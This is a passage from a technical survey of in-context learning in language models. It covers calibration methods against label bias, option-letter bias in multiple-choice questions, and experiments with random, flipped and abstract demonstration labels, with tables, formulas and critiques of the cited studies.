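Here $\mu_n$ is the center of cluster $n$, $\Sigma_n$ describes its spread and $\alpha_n$ is its share of the inputs. The clusters are unlabeled, so Han and colleagues chose the matching of clusters to labels with the highest total log-probability at the centers. If the model tends to give one cluster a higher probability of Positive than the other, that cluster is labeled Positive, even if both centers are above 50%. A new input gets the label of the cluster that fits it best. This step ignores the shares $\alpha_n$, because classes may be more or less common in the test data than in the data used for fitting.

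Averaged over nine datasets and several models, prototypical calibration was 13 points more accurate than plain prompting and 6 points more accurate than contextual calibration. With eight demonstrations on AG News, the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 scored 42.9% uncalibrated, 55.9% with contextual calibration and 75.5% with prototypical calibration. But prototypical calibration sometimes did worse than contextual calibration. With four demonstrations on TREC, the 176-billion-parameter Bloom scored 56.8% with prototypical calibration and 64.8% with contextual calibration.

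Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, proposed something much simpler, which is to average the model's scores over a batch of real inputs and subtract the average. With $s(y \mid x, C)$ as the log-probability of label $y$ and $M$ inputs in the batch,

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in L} \left[ s(y \mid x, C) - \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} s(y \mid x_i, C) \right].$$

If the model leans towards Positive on every review, the average includes that lean, and subtracting the average removes it. The method needs no extra runs of the model, and about ten unlabeled inputs were enough for good results. Clustering needed more than 500 before accuracy settled.

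Zhou and colleagues compared the methods on 13 tasks with the small and large versions of Google's PaLM 2, using one demonstration per class. The table shows accuracy for the small version. In QNLI, the model must decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. In WiC, it must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

| Task | Uncalibrated | "N/A" | Random task words | Clusters | Batch average |
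|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 93.6% | 95.5% | 94.3% | 95.7% | 95.4% |
| QNLI | 81.2% | 56.9% | 65.6% | 69.8% | 82.5% |
| CB | 45.7% | 29.6% | 65.7% | 81.1% | 78.2% |
| WiC | 50.7% | 50.6% | 50.0% | 51.4% | 61.1% |
| Average of 13 tasks | 66.2% | 62.4% | 65.0% | 67.7% | 74.4% |

All four methods help on single film reviews, but the "N/A" method fails badly on QNLI and CB, which involve pairs of texts. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the prompt using "N/A" as both question and answer, since the model takes one of two identical strings to follow from the other. The input meant to be neutral then favors "entailment", and the correction wrongly penalizes that label. This could also be why contextual calibration helped GPT-3 so little on RTE.

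Batch calibration raised the large version's average accuracy from 75.2% to 81.1%, but lowered its accuracy on two paraphrase tasks, from 73.2% to 70.4% on MRPC and from 82.6% to 79.6% on QQP. Subtracting the full batch average evidently can correct too much or too little. When Zhou and colleagues multiplied the batch average by a strength $\gamma$ chosen on labeled examples, the small version's accuracy rose from 68.6% to 74.3% on MRPC and from 75.0% to 83.9% on CB, although its average accuracy over all 13 tasks rose by only one percentage point.

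### Option letters in multiple-choice questions

The letters that label multiple-choice answers have almost no meaning of their own, since "A" stands for something different in every question, but models are still biased toward some letters. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested 20 models, mostly without demonstrations. They moved every correct answer on the MMLU exam to the same letter, repeating this for each letter. Llama-30B scored 53.1% with the original arrangement, 68.2% when every correct answer was A and 41.2% when it was D. GPT-3.5-turbo ranged from 60.9% (D) to 74.2% (C). With all the correct answers at A, Llama-30B scored higher than GPT-3.5-turbo, which had led by 14 points on the original exam.

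Either the letter itself or its place in the list could cause such a preference. Zheng and colleagues measured the preference by comparing how often the model was right when the correct answer was A, B, C or D, and taking the standard deviation of the four rates. For GPT-3.5-turbo on MMLU it was 5.5 points. Shuffling the letters, so that the first option might be labeled C, left it at 5.1. Removing the letters and asking for the text of the answer reduced it to 1.0, so the letters were mostly responsible in this model. Other models, including Llama-30B, still clearly preferred certain positions without the letters. Removing the letters also lowered accuracy in most cases, so it is a poor remedy.

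Warnings didn't help either. Telling GPT-3.5-turbo that the options were in random order and that it should consider them fairly left the spread at 6.1 points, and asking it to reason step by step left it at 4.5. Adding five demonstrations reduced the bias in some models but could also change its direction. Llama-30B, for example, avoided option C without demonstrations but favored it with five.

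Zheng and colleagues' correction, PriDe, estimates the preference by rotating the options. For a small sample of questions, the experimenter runs the model once for each rotation, so that with four options every answer text appears once at A, once at B, once at C and once at D. Averaging the log-probability of a letter over the rotations cancels the influence of the texts, because each letter has carried all of them. If $d_i$ is a letter, $q$ the question and $x^I$ the list of options in rotation $I$, the estimated preference is

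$$P_{\text{prior}}(d_i \mid q) = \operatorname{softmax}\left( \frac{1}{n} \sum_{I} \log P(d_i \mid q, x^I) \right),$$

where $n$ is the number of options and the softmax turns the averages into probabilities that sum to one. The experimenter averages this over the sampled questions and then divides each letter's probability by it on all the others. For 1,000 four-option questions with a 5% sample, this takes 1,150 runs of the model, compared with 4,000 for rotating the options of every question.

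Averaged over the 20 models, PriDe reduced the bias more than full rotation did with the same small amount of computation. When Zheng and colleagues estimated the preference on one subject area and applied it to another, the bias still fell, though accuracy dropped slightly when the areas were very different. Unlike batch calibration, PriDe isn't affected by how often each letter is correct in the sample, because the experimenter balances the letters by rotating the options.

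### Calibrating on the demonstrations themselves

Fei and colleagues drew their words from the test set, and Zhou and colleagues averaged over it. Jang, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Rectifying Demonstration Shortcut in In-Context Learning*, object that someone teaching a model a new task can't be expected to have the whole test set, whereas the demonstrations are always available.

They also identified a bias that balanced labels don't prevent. They built four AG News prompts with the same labels in the same order, but chose the articles in each prompt to lean towards one topic. In the business prompt, for example, an article labeled "world" described an investment conference in Vietnam. On test articles divided equally among the four classes, GPT-J gave "business" an average probability of 34% after the business prompt and 25% after the world-news prompt. Jang and colleagues call this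 a "demonstration shortcut", meaning that the model relies on its semantic prior about the demonstrated texts instead of on their labels. This is almost the opposite of picking up a planted feature, where the model learns too readily from the text-label pairs.

Their correction removes one demonstration at a time from a prompt of $K$ demonstrations and asks the model to label it using the others. Writing $P_i$ for the resulting label probabilities and $P_{R(i)}$ for those obtained after shuffling the words of the same text, they divide by the average:

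$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in L} \frac{P(y \mid x, C)}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \left( \lambda P_i(y) + (1-\lambda) P_{R(i)}(y) \right)}.$$

The weight $\lambda$ was 0.5 in most experiments. Across 27 datasets, the method raised the average F1 score by 23% for Llama 2 with ordinary label words, and by 27% for open GPT-style models of 2.7 to 20 billion parameters with arbitrary numbers as labels. For GPT-J, the score rose from 0.48 to 0.60 with ordinary labels and from 0.40 to 0.49 with numbers. Replacing the shuffled texts with "N/A" removed nearly all of the benefit.

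Jang and colleagues present the result with numbers as better learning of new input-label mappings. But the correction divides by the same denominator for every test input, so it can only bring out distinctions the model was already making. GPT-J must therefore have learned more of the new mapping than its uncalibrated answers showed.

*Beyond Performance*, whose definition of label bias appears in the first section, introduces a similar method called leave-one-out calibration. It averages the held-out probabilities within each label and then across labels, so that a prompt with six Positive demonstrations and two Negative ones doesn't exaggerate the model's bias towards Positive.

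### How much label bias remains

Most of these papers report accuracy or F1 scores, which can rise while a good deal of bias remains. *Beyond Performance* measures the bias directly, on 279 tasks and ten models of 7 to 40 billion parameters, half of them instruction-tuned. Its first measure is the standard deviation of accuracy across classes, divided by overall accuracy. If a model is right on 90% of Positive reviews and 30% of Negative ones, and the classes are equally common, the standard deviation is 30 points and overall accuracy is 60%, which gives 0.5. The second measure is how far the model's average label probabilities are from equal. Average probabilities of 55% for one label and 45% for the other give a score of 0.05.

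With two demonstrations or none, the Llama 2 models scored 0.6 or more on the first measure, and those without instruction tuning scored around 0.9. Scores fell to about 0.4 with eight demonstrations, and adding more hardly lowered them further. Part of the score may reflect some classes being harder to recognize, which the measure can't separate from label bias. Larger size and instruction tuning both made accuracy more even across classes but often made the average probabilities less even, which suggests that the models had become more confident about some labels than others. The number of demonstrations per label had surprisingly little effect on these measures. On two-class tasks with eight demonstrations, an uneven split mattered only when one label had a single demonstration or none.

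Calibration with "N/A" gave the Llama 2 models little or no improvement and substantially increased the bias of the instruction-tuned ones. Random task words helped when there were few demonstrations, but mostly failed on instruction-tuned models with eight or more. *Beyond Performance* suggests this is likely because instruction tuning uses well-formed inputs, which are unlike placeholders and scrambled text. Leave-one-out calibration, which uses real inputs, did far better with 8 or 16 demonstrations and nearly matched the accuracy of fine-tuning on 16 labeled examples, but accuracy was still noticeably uneven across classes.

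Results for newer models are less encouraging. *TriCalRAG* (Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary, 2026) had Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-Small-22B decide whether short extracts from computer logs showed an anomaly. Half of the extracts did. The two models, four datasets and three kinds of prompt gave 24 combinations, and the paper counted a combination as degenerate if the model flagged fewer than 15% or more than 85% of the extracts.

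| Prompt | Uncalibrated | "N/A"-style calibration | Batch calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 5 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Two fixed demonstrations | 6 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Three similar labeled extracts | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Batch calibration can leave a model giving nearly every input the same label because a few extreme scores can distort the average it subtracts. If nine extracts have log-odds of +1 and one has −9, the average is zero, so the correction does nothing and the model still flags 90% of them. This may explain Patel and colleagues' result, but they don't report the scores.

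The third kind of prompt, which supplies the labeled extracts most similar to the test extract, was never degenerate without calibration. Patel and colleagues conclude that retrieval has an effect that a fixed correction to the labels cannot reproduce. The evidence is consistent with this, but the search excluded only the test extract itself, so near-duplicates among the retrieved extracts may have made the task easier. Patel and colleagues also measured how balanced the calibrated answers were, which is different from how accurate they were.

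### Why a fixed correction cannot remove a cue that varies

Except for the clustering method, every method above adjusts each label by an amount that doesn't depend on the test input. This suits biases from label frequency, order and common words, because they affect every input equally, but it doesn't suit cues that occur in only some inputs.

An illustrative model, with invented numbers, answers Positive whenever a review's score is above zero. The score is the review's meaning, plus 0.5 because the prompt favors Positive, plus 2 if the review contains a word that an experimenter planted in the Positive demonstrations. An "N/A" query has no meaning and doesn't contain the word, so its score is just the 0.5 from the prompt. If the meanings of all the reviews in a batch average out to zero and half of the reviews contain the word, the average score is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, which also includes the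 word's effect.

| Review | Meaning | Score | Score minus 0.5 | Score minus 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative, with the word | −1.2 | 1.3 | 0.8 (wrong) | −0.2 (right) |
| Positive, without the word | +0.8 | 1.3 | 0.8 (right) | −0.2 (wrong) |

Removing the prompt bias leaves the negative review on the wrong side of zero. Subtracting the batch average corrects this but misclassifies a positive review that the model had got right. A different constant wouldn't help, because both reviews have a score of 1.3 and any rule that uses only the score must give them the same label. This includes prototypical calibration, however flexible its cluster boundaries are. The information that separates the two reviews is in the text, but the score combines it with the effect of the word.

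If every review contained the planted word, its effect would be a constant 2 and batch calibration would remove it completely. Someone who knew about the word could also subtract 2.5 from the reviews that contain it and 0.5 from the rest. But spurious cues cause trouble largely because nobody has noticed them. When a cue is unknown, a remedy has to change what the model computes for each input, either through the prompt, as retrieved examples do, or through further training.

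### Skewed batches, hidden probabilities and written answers

Batch calibration treats any lean toward one label in the batch's average score as bias, but the batch may actually contain more examples of that label. Suppose an unbiased model gives good reviews log-odds of +2 and bad ones −2, and 80% of the reviews in a batch are good. The average is 1.2, and subtracting it turns a mildly favorable review with log-odds of +1 Negative. The unlabeled scores can't show whether the prompt or the reviews caused the lean. Calibrating with random task words carries a similar risk, since words drawn mostly from hateful tweets could legitimately favor "hate". Leave-one-out calibration avoids the problem by averaging within each label first, but this requires labels, which only the demonstrations have.

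All the methods also need the probabilities of the label words, and companies that offer models as a service don't always disclose them. Zheng and colleagues had no access to them for GPT-3.5-turbo, so they sampled 100 answers per question and used the frequencies as estimates. This is expensive and imprecise. A letter with a true probability of 1% fails to appear in 100 samples more than a third of the time, and an estimate of zero can't be used as a divisor.

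Free-form answers are even harder to calibrate because there is no short list of labels to correct. For fact retrieval and information extraction, Zhao and colleagues calibrated only the first token of the answer, over a vocabulary of about 50,000, and let the model continue from there. They justified this by observing that the rest of GPT-3's answer was almost fixed once it had produced the first token. The same can't be assumed of instruction-tuned models, whose first-token probabilities can indicate a different answer from the one they write. *TriCalRAG* likewise reports calibration results from a separate experiment on label probabilities, while its main results come from the models' written verdicts.

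## From 2022: random labels and whether models use the demonstrated labels at all

Majority label bias and recency bias show that models respond to the labels in a prompt, but a model could have both biases without using which label goes with which input. In 2022, researchers tested whether this pairing matters by randomly relabeling the demonstrated texts.

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested random labels on 26 datasets, 16 for classification and 10 with multiple-choice questions. Their prompts usually held 16 demonstrations, and they drew each random label uniformly from the task's own labels. They used six language models, from GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) to GPT-3 (175 billion), and counted them as 12 because they ran each with two methods. The direct method, which is the usual one, picks the most probable label given the input,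 maximizing $P(y \mid x, C)$. The channel method picks the label that makes the input most probable, maximizing $P(x \mid y, C)$.

Random labels lowered the scores of nearly all the models by 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average loss of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. When Min and colleagues made every label wrong, MetaICL (GPT-2 Large trained further on many tasks in the few-shot format) kept 92% of the improvement from demonstrations in classification, while GPT-J's performance fell by nearly 10%. They concluded that a model may ignore the task that the demonstrations define and rely on its semantic prior.

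Some of the small losses in accuracy are weak evidence that models make little use of the demonstrated labels. On many classification datasets, three of the models (GPT-2, GPT-J and the 6.7-billion-parameter fairseq model), when used directly, did not clearly beat guessing even with correct labels, so random labels could not lower their accuracy much. Min and colleagues could afford to run GPT-3 on only six of the datasets.

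### What the demonstrations still provide

If the pairing adds so little, the benefit of demonstrations must come from something else. Min and colleagues changed other properties one at a time. Replacing the demonstrated inputs with random sentences from news articles lowered scores by a further 3 to 16 points in most of the models they tried. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points with the direct method but by no more than 2 with the channel method, which doesn't have to produce a label. Listing only the inputs or only the labels worked about as well as giving no demonstrations, or worse.

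Demonstrations show a model which labels are available, what kind of text to expect, and that a label follows each text. In classification, direct MetaICL kept 95% of its gain from demonstrations when they consisted of news sentences with random labels.

*When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) argues that correctly labeled demonstrations can do harm if their inputs are written differently from the texts the model has to classify, because the mismatch changes how the model interprets the context.

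### Why a second group found larger losses

Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, objected that averages over many datasets hid large effects. They varied the percentage $s$ of correct labels in the prompt and fitted a straight line to the accuracy $y$:

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s.$$

The slope $\beta_1$ measures sensitivity. Across 17 classification datasets in this set-up, it was about 0.31, meaning that accuracy was about 31 points lower with all-wrong labels than with all-correct ones. On individual datasets, it ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815.

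Their second measure compares the loss from random labels with the whole benefit of correct demonstrations:

$$\text{GLER} = \frac{y_{\text{correct}} - y_{\text{random}}}{y_{\text{correct}} - y_{\text{none}}},$$

where $y_{\text{none}}$ is accuracy without demonstrations. On SST-2, the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX scored 88.3% with correct labels, 84.9% with random ones and 74.5% with no demonstrations, which gives 0.24. For GPT-J the figures were 90.3%, 53.6% and 75.5%, which gives 2.5. (Yoo and colleagues cap the measure at 1.) With random labels, GPT-J would have done better without any demonstrations.

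Much of the disagreement between the two groups comes from label frequency. Drawing labels with equal odds breaks the pairing, but in an unbalanced dataset it also makes rare labels far more common in the prompt. Yoo and colleagues included a condition that avoids this by shuffling the correct labels among the demonstrations. The table averages their accuracy figures over 16 datasets. (It leaves out the seventeenth because GPT-J's printed results for it duplicate those for another dataset.)

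| Labels in the demonstrations | GPT-J | GPT-NeoX |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 62.2% | 64.7% |
| Correct labels, shuffled | 56.7% | 57.2% |
| Random, with equal odds | 43.5% | 48.5% |
| No demonstrations | 41.6% | 43.0% |

Shuffling lowers accuracy by 5.5 points for GPT-J and 7.5 for GPT-NeoX, while equal-odds labels lower it by a further 13 and 9 points. Shuffling understates the value of pairing inputs with their correct labels, since many labels in an unbalanced set are still right afterward. Even so, majority label bias probably accounts for a large part of the lost accuracy. On the hate speech dataset with the steepest slope, for example, GPT-J's accuracy fell from 80.5% with correct labels to 14.0% with all-wrong ones, but was 87.7% with shuffled labels.

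Yoo and colleagues suspected this and repeated the test on unbalanced datasets, putting equal numbers of each label in the prompt. The average slope was still 0.19 for GPT-NeoX and 0.31 for GPT-J, so the pairing of inputs with labels also mattered. They also found that the channel method, calibration with neutral inputs and more detailed templates each reduced sensitivity. Min and colleagues relied heavily on the channel method, and they scored classification with Macro-F1, which rewards a model less for matching the most frequent class.

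Sensitivity was lowest on tasks where the models barely beat guessing. It rose as the number of demonstrations increased from 1 to 16. It also generally rose with model size up to 6 billion parameters, then levelled off between there and the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, although accuracy with correct labels kept improving. The model-size comparison used only six datasets and a single run of GPT-3.

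### Ignoring labels or averaging them out

Even where random labels do no harm, the model may still be reading them. Suppose that in a two-class task each demonstration pushes the answer towards the right class by $\alpha_i$ if its label is correct, and away from it by the same amount if its label is wrong. If $s_0(x)$ is the support from the semantic prior and each label is correct with probability $p$, the expected support for the right class is

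$$s_0(x) + (2p - 1)\sum_i \alpha_i.$$

With random labels, $p$ is one half, so the second term is zero and the answer depends only on the prior. A model that uses every label then gives the same answers, on average, as one that ignores them all. Correct labels would add $\sum_i \alpha_i$, but this changes few answers if the prior already favors the right answer for most inputs.

All-wrong labels separate the two explanations because the effects of the labels add up instead of cancelling. MetaICL's performance dropped only slightly with all-wrong labels, which means that it largely ignored the pairing of inputs and labels. On SST-2, Yoo and colleagues found that models differed. GPT-NeoX scored 70.7% with all-wrong labels, close to its score without demonstrations, which suggests that it kept to its prior. GPT-J fell to 49.4%, and its F1 score indicates that it gave nearly every review the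 same label, so it neither kept to its prior nor adopted the reversed rule.

Averaging also predicts that results will vary between prompts. With 16 random labels in a two-class task, the number of correct labels will be at least 10 or at most 6 in 45% of prompts. GPT-NeoX's standard deviation on SST-2 was larger with random labels (11.3 points) than with correct ones (5.1), but the experiment had only five runs per condition. GPT-NeoX scored 84.9% with random labels and 70.8% with exactly half of them correct. Both conditions contain eight correct labels on average and should give similar results, so the 14-point gap shows how noisy such comparisons are.

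The weights $\alpha_i$ needn't be equal either. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling In-Context Learning*, propose that a demonstration's label matters mainly when the demonstration's text resembles the test input. Randomly chosen demonstrations rarely resemble it, which would explain why random labels often seem harmless. As an extreme case, they included the test input itself among the demonstrations, with a correct or an incorrect label. They also checked whether the model had recognized the task. To do this, they decoded its internal states at a demonstrated label into words and looked for one that names the task, such as "capital" after "France" and "Paris".

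On tasks the models recognized, a similar demonstration with an incorrect label lowered accuracy below its level with no similar demonstration. Smaller models tended to copy the wrong label, while larger ones, up to 40 billion parameters, more often kept to their prior. On tasks the models didn't recognize, they copied the similar demonstration's label, and larger models did this more because they were better at spotting the similarity. Greater size can therefore make a model rely more or less on a demonstrated label, depending on whether it already knows the task. Two of the three recognized tasks were sets of only 50 handmade pairs, so the result for recognized tasks needs more support.

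### Recognition and learning at different sizes

Pan and colleagues used random labels to measure task recognition. To measure task learning, they used abstract labels, such as numbers, in a template that doesn't mention the task. They compared both with correct labels, testing GPT-3 and two families of open models, LLaMA and OPT, on 16 classification datasets with up to 32 demonstrations.

Recognition was present at every model size and hardly grew. With eight demonstrations and random labels, the smallest GPT-3 (350 million parameters) scored about 10 points above guessing. Learning grew with both model size and the number of demonstrations. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and the 66-billion-parameter OPT did as well with numbers as labels as they did with the correct labels. The table averages GPT-3's accuracy on four of the datasets: one on detecting hateful tweets, two on political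 or religious stance, and one on whether one sentence follows from another.

| GPT-3 parameters | Random labels, 8 → 32 demonstrations | Numbers as labels, 8 → 32 | Correct labels, 8 → 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 45% → 38% | 37% → 43% | 45% → 41% |
| 1.3 billion | 47% → 43% | 38% → 43% | 51% → 44% |
| 6.7 billion | 45% → 44% | 39% → 47% | 47% → 49% |
| 175 billion | 43% → 39% | 42% → 54% | 44% → 47% |

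Each figure rests on 150 test inputs per dataset, so differences of two or three points mean little. The larger differences in the bottom row are harder to dismiss. There, extra demonstrations raised the largest model's accuracy with numbers as labels by 12 points, to 15 points above its accuracy with random labels. Correct labels did best over the full set of 16 datasets, but on these four the largest model did better with numbers than with correct labels. Learning improved more steeply in sentiment analysis than in tasks that compare two sentences.

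The random condition may underestimate task recognition in large models. A model that learns from demonstration pairs will also pick up accidental patterns in random ones, which can make it miss answers that its prior would have got right. Recognition could therefore improve as models get larger while accuracy stays flat, because these patterns also cause more errors.

Evidence from inside the models supports the idea that they can use the set of labels separately from how inputs and labels are paired. Yang and colleagues found that the attention heads most responsible for recognition attend more to the demonstrated labels, while those responsible for learning attend more to the test input. Induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, helped mainly by keeping the answer within the set of labels and did little to favor the correct label.

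### Competition during pretraining

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) studied how the two abilities develop together during training (*Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*). They tested saved checkpoints of open models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, taken at 16 points during training and at the end. They counted an interval between checkpoints as competitive if accuracy with random labels and accuracy with abstract labels moved in opposite directions, each by more than one percentage point. This happened in 38% of intervals for Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-7B and 56% for MiniCPM-2B. They measured the intensity of competition as the loss in one ability divided by the gain in the other. Models with higher average intensity tended to have lower final accuracy on correctly labeled prompts (correlation −0.59). In the Pythia family, competition started earlier in larger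 models but was mostly less intense.

These figures don't establish that one ability grows at the other's expense. Two unrelated scores that both fluctuate will move in opposite directions half the time. For Pythia-6.9B, the share of competitive intervals was 12.5% with 8 checkpoints and 53% with 32, so the share depends heavily on how often the scores are measured. The correlation comes from at most eleven models and could be due to chance.

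The two abilities seem to lead to different mistakes, so combining them can improve results. Wang and colleagues added the label probabilities of two Pythia-1B checkpoints, the one that was best with random labels and the one that was best with abstract labels, weighting each by how well it did. The pair reached 56.3%, compared with 44.6% for Pythia-1B alone and 51.7% for Pythia-12B. Two checkpoints picked at random still reached 52.7%, so most of the gain came from combining two kinds of prompt rather than from choosing the best checkpoint for each ability.

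### The cost of ignoring labels

A model that ignores how demonstrations pair inputs with labels can't be misled by wrong labels, but it also can't learn a new rule from the demonstrations. If a company sorts its messages into "A" and "B" by its own rule, the pairs are the only evidence of that rule. Min and colleagues also concluded that in-context learning may fail on any task whose input-label mapping the model did not pick up in pretraining. In the table above, the largest GPT-3 gained the most from new labels. With 32 demonstrations, it also lost 8 points when familiar labels became random, compared with 3 for the smallest model. The ability to learn from the pairs plausibly explains both results.

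Errors in demonstrations are a practical problem when models do use the demonstrated labels. People inevitably make mistakes when labeling data, and Kang and Song (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels*, report a method that limits the resulting loss in performance. *On the Noise Robustness of In-Context Learning for Text Generation* (2024) found that faulty demonstrations significantly hurt performance on tasks with free-form answers, although earlier work had found classification fairly robust. Free-form tasks have no short list of labels that demonstrations could show, so a wrong answer in the prompt may deprive the model of more of the information it needs.

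Work since 2025 has not settled how much the pairing of inputs with labels matters. *Learn to Select* (2025) tested reversed labels (covered in the next section) and arbitrary ones, and reports that label correctness can affect accuracy substantially. Reversing the labels had a stronger effect on two sentiment datasets than on Subj, where the line between subjective and objective is less obvious.

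*When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) repeated the shuffling experiment with two models that accept audio, Qwen2.5-Omni and Phi-4-Multimodal. Shuffling the labels among the clips did not affect how well the models kept to the required answer format. When recognizing emotion (four labels) and gender (two labels), the models relied largely on the label text and made little use of the paired audio. Both tasks have familiar labels, so a model could do them by recognition alone. Testing whether these models could learn an unfamiliar mapping from sound to label would require abstract labels.

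## From 2023: flipped labels and the claim that larger models override what they know

Flipped labels show more clearly than random ones whether a model uses the demonstrated mapping, because they consistently contradict its semantic prior, which is what it already associates with the label words. In 2023, Jerry Wei and colleagues used flipped labels to test whether larger models are better at overriding this prior. They concluded that the ability emerges only in large models. In later experiments, some fairly small models also followed flipped labels when the prompt contained enough of them, which complicates that conclusion.

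### The experiment with five model families

Jerry Wei and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3, InstructGPT and Codex models, Google's PaLM, and Flan-PaLM, an instruction-tuned version of PaLM. The flipped-label tasks included classifying sentiment in film reviews and financial text, detecting hate speech and duplicate questions, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Each prompt had 16 demonstrations per class, and the researchers used 100 test inputs from each dataset. They increased the share of flipped labels in the demonstrations from 0% to 100% and scored every answer against the true labels.

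With every label flipped, the average accuracy of text-davinci-002, an InstructGPT model, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%. The accuracy of GPT-3 models fell no further than chance, and that of small models in the other families changed little and often stayed above chance.

The evidence that size causes the difference is weaker than these figures suggest. OpenAI had not published the sizes of the InstructGPT and Codex models, so the paper's ordering of them by size is an assumption. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, behaved like the small models, and the paper counts it as small for that reason, which removes the clearest counterexample to its claim. That model also did no better than guessing on duplicate questions and entailment with correct labels, so reversing its answers on those tasks wouldn't take its accuracy below chance. PaLM gives the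 cleanest comparison because its versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters share their training data and procedure.

Results also varied by task. On Subj, where the model separates subjective from objective sentences, accuracy fell in every model family and at every size. Jerry Wei and colleagues could not explain this. Models may associate such sentences only weakly with the words "subjective" and "objective", and so have less to override. But *Learn to Select* later found that reversed labels affected Subj less than sentiment, so this explanation is uncertain.

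### Turning accuracy into a share of answers

Accuracy under flipped labels is easier to interpret as the share of answers that follow the flipped rule. Let $a$ be the accuracy with correct labels, $c$ the accuracy with flipped ones, and $f$ the share of answers that follow the flipped rule. In a two-class task,

$$c = a(1-f) + (1-a)f, \qquad \text{so} \qquad f = \frac{a-c}{2a-1}.$$

The first term counts correct answers that follow the usual rule. The second counts answers the model would have got wrong but that become right by accident when reversed. For text-davinci-002, $f$ is $(0.903 - 0.225)/0.806$, or about 0.84. PaLM's accuracy of 31% implies that $f$ is 0.69 if the model was perfect with correct labels, and higher if it wasn't.

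This calculation assumes that a model following the flipped rule always reverses the answer it would otherwise have given, that it is equally likely to follow the rule whether that answer would have been right or wrong, and that every answer is one of the two labels. The last assumption sometimes fails. Jerry Wei and colleagues note that small models occasionally responded to a question in the duplicate-question task instead of labeling the pair. Suppose a model with 90% accuracy never follows the flipped labels but gives unusable output for a fifth of the inputs. Its accuracy drops to 72%, and the formula wrongly gives 23% as the share of its answers that followed the flipped rule.

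A 50% score is still ambiguous under the formula, so GPT-3's fall to chance could have several explanations, including random answers or the same label every time. Scores well below 50% are more informative, because neither of those would produce them on balanced data. The value of 0.84 also comes from accuracies averaged over several datasets, so the model may have followed the flipped rule almost always on some and much less often on others.

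### Learning "foo" and "bar"

In a second experiment, Jerry Wei and colleagues replaced the label words with "foo" and "bar", so the model had to learn the mapping but had no conflicting associations to override. Larger models usually lost less accuracy from this change than smaller ones. The largest GPT-3 was again an exception, losing more than the smaller GPT-3 models on many tasks.

Only the largest models could learn some of the tasks. On entailment, PaLM stayed near chance at 8 and 62 billion parameters but scored well above it at 540 billion. The largest Codex model scored over 80% on both entailment and hate speech, while the two smaller ones scored around chance. But even small models beat chance on film reviews, financial sentiment, question types and Subj. Many small models can therefore learn an arbitrary mapping if the underlying distinction is easy for them.

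Comparing the two experiments helps to explain why models fail to follow flipped labels. Nearly every model did better with "foo" and "bar" than with flipped labels when the paper scored both by agreement with the demonstrated mapping. The gap was largest in medium-sized models such as InstructGPT's text-curie-001, where it reached 74 points on film reviews. That model could learn which reviews went with which symbol, but it failed with flipped labels because it had already learned meanings for "positive" and "negative".

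Other words in the prompt could also reactivate the semantic prior. When the template changed from "Input" and "Output" to words related to the task, such as "Review" and "Sentiment", the smallest Codex model became less accurate with "foo" and "bar" as labels on all three datasets tested. The largest was hardly affected. A template that would normally help a model recognize the task can apparently make it harder for a small model to learn arbitrary labels.

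Jerry Wei and colleagues also tested whether a learned mapping carries over to a different collection of texts. They took demonstrations from one dataset of film-review sentences and test inputs from another, and kept "foo" and "bar" as labels.

| InstructGPT model, smallest to largest | Both from SST-2 | SST-2, then Rotten Tomatoes | Rotten Tomatoes, then SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-ada-001 | 80% | 54% | 44% |
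| text-babbage-001 | 91% | 63% | 61% |
| text-curie-001 | 94% | 90% | 90% |
| text-davinci-001 | 93% | 93% | 92% |

Film sentiment is the intended task in every column, so a model that had learned to map favorable reviews to "bar" should lose little accuracy. The two larger models' results fit this prediction. The smallest may have relied partly on something peculiar to SST-2, or the change in writing may simply have lowered its accuracy. Either way, this is evidence that larger models can infer a more general rule, which the flipped-label scores alone don't show.

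Tests with numbers instead of text give a less consistent picture of size. Each input was a list of $N$ integers $x_1, \dots, x_N$, and the label depended on whether a weighted sum exceeded a hidden threshold:

$$y = 1 \quad \text{if} \quad \sum_{j=1}^{N} w_j x_j > t.$$

The prompt gave 16 labeled lists per class but neither the weights $w_j$ nor the threshold $t$. With 16 numbers per list, the largest Codex model beat chance by 19 points and the smaller ones by no more than 9. But PaLM's three sizes performed about equally well on lists of up to eight numbers. Jerry Wei and colleagues accept that parameter count alone doesn't explain the Codex result. The Codex models may also differ in their training, so size alone may not explain that family's sudden gains on the text tasks either.

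### Instruction tuning strengthens both abilities, unequally

Instruction tuning made PaLM better at learning new labels and less likely to follow flipped ones. When the labels were "foo" and "bar", the 8-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM beat the ordinary PaLM of the same size by an average of 9.6 points and nearly matched the 62-billion model. There were exceptions, such as the Subj dataset, where the ordinary 8-billion model scored 23 points higher. With flipped labels, every Flan-PaLM model stayed closer to the true answers than its untuned counterpart on every dataset tested, and none fell below chance on average.

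Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, offer a plausible explanation for this pattern. In ordinary instruction tuning, the instruction and the label words already define the task, so a model can succeed without learning from the demonstrations. This training therefore rewards task recognition more reliably than task learning.

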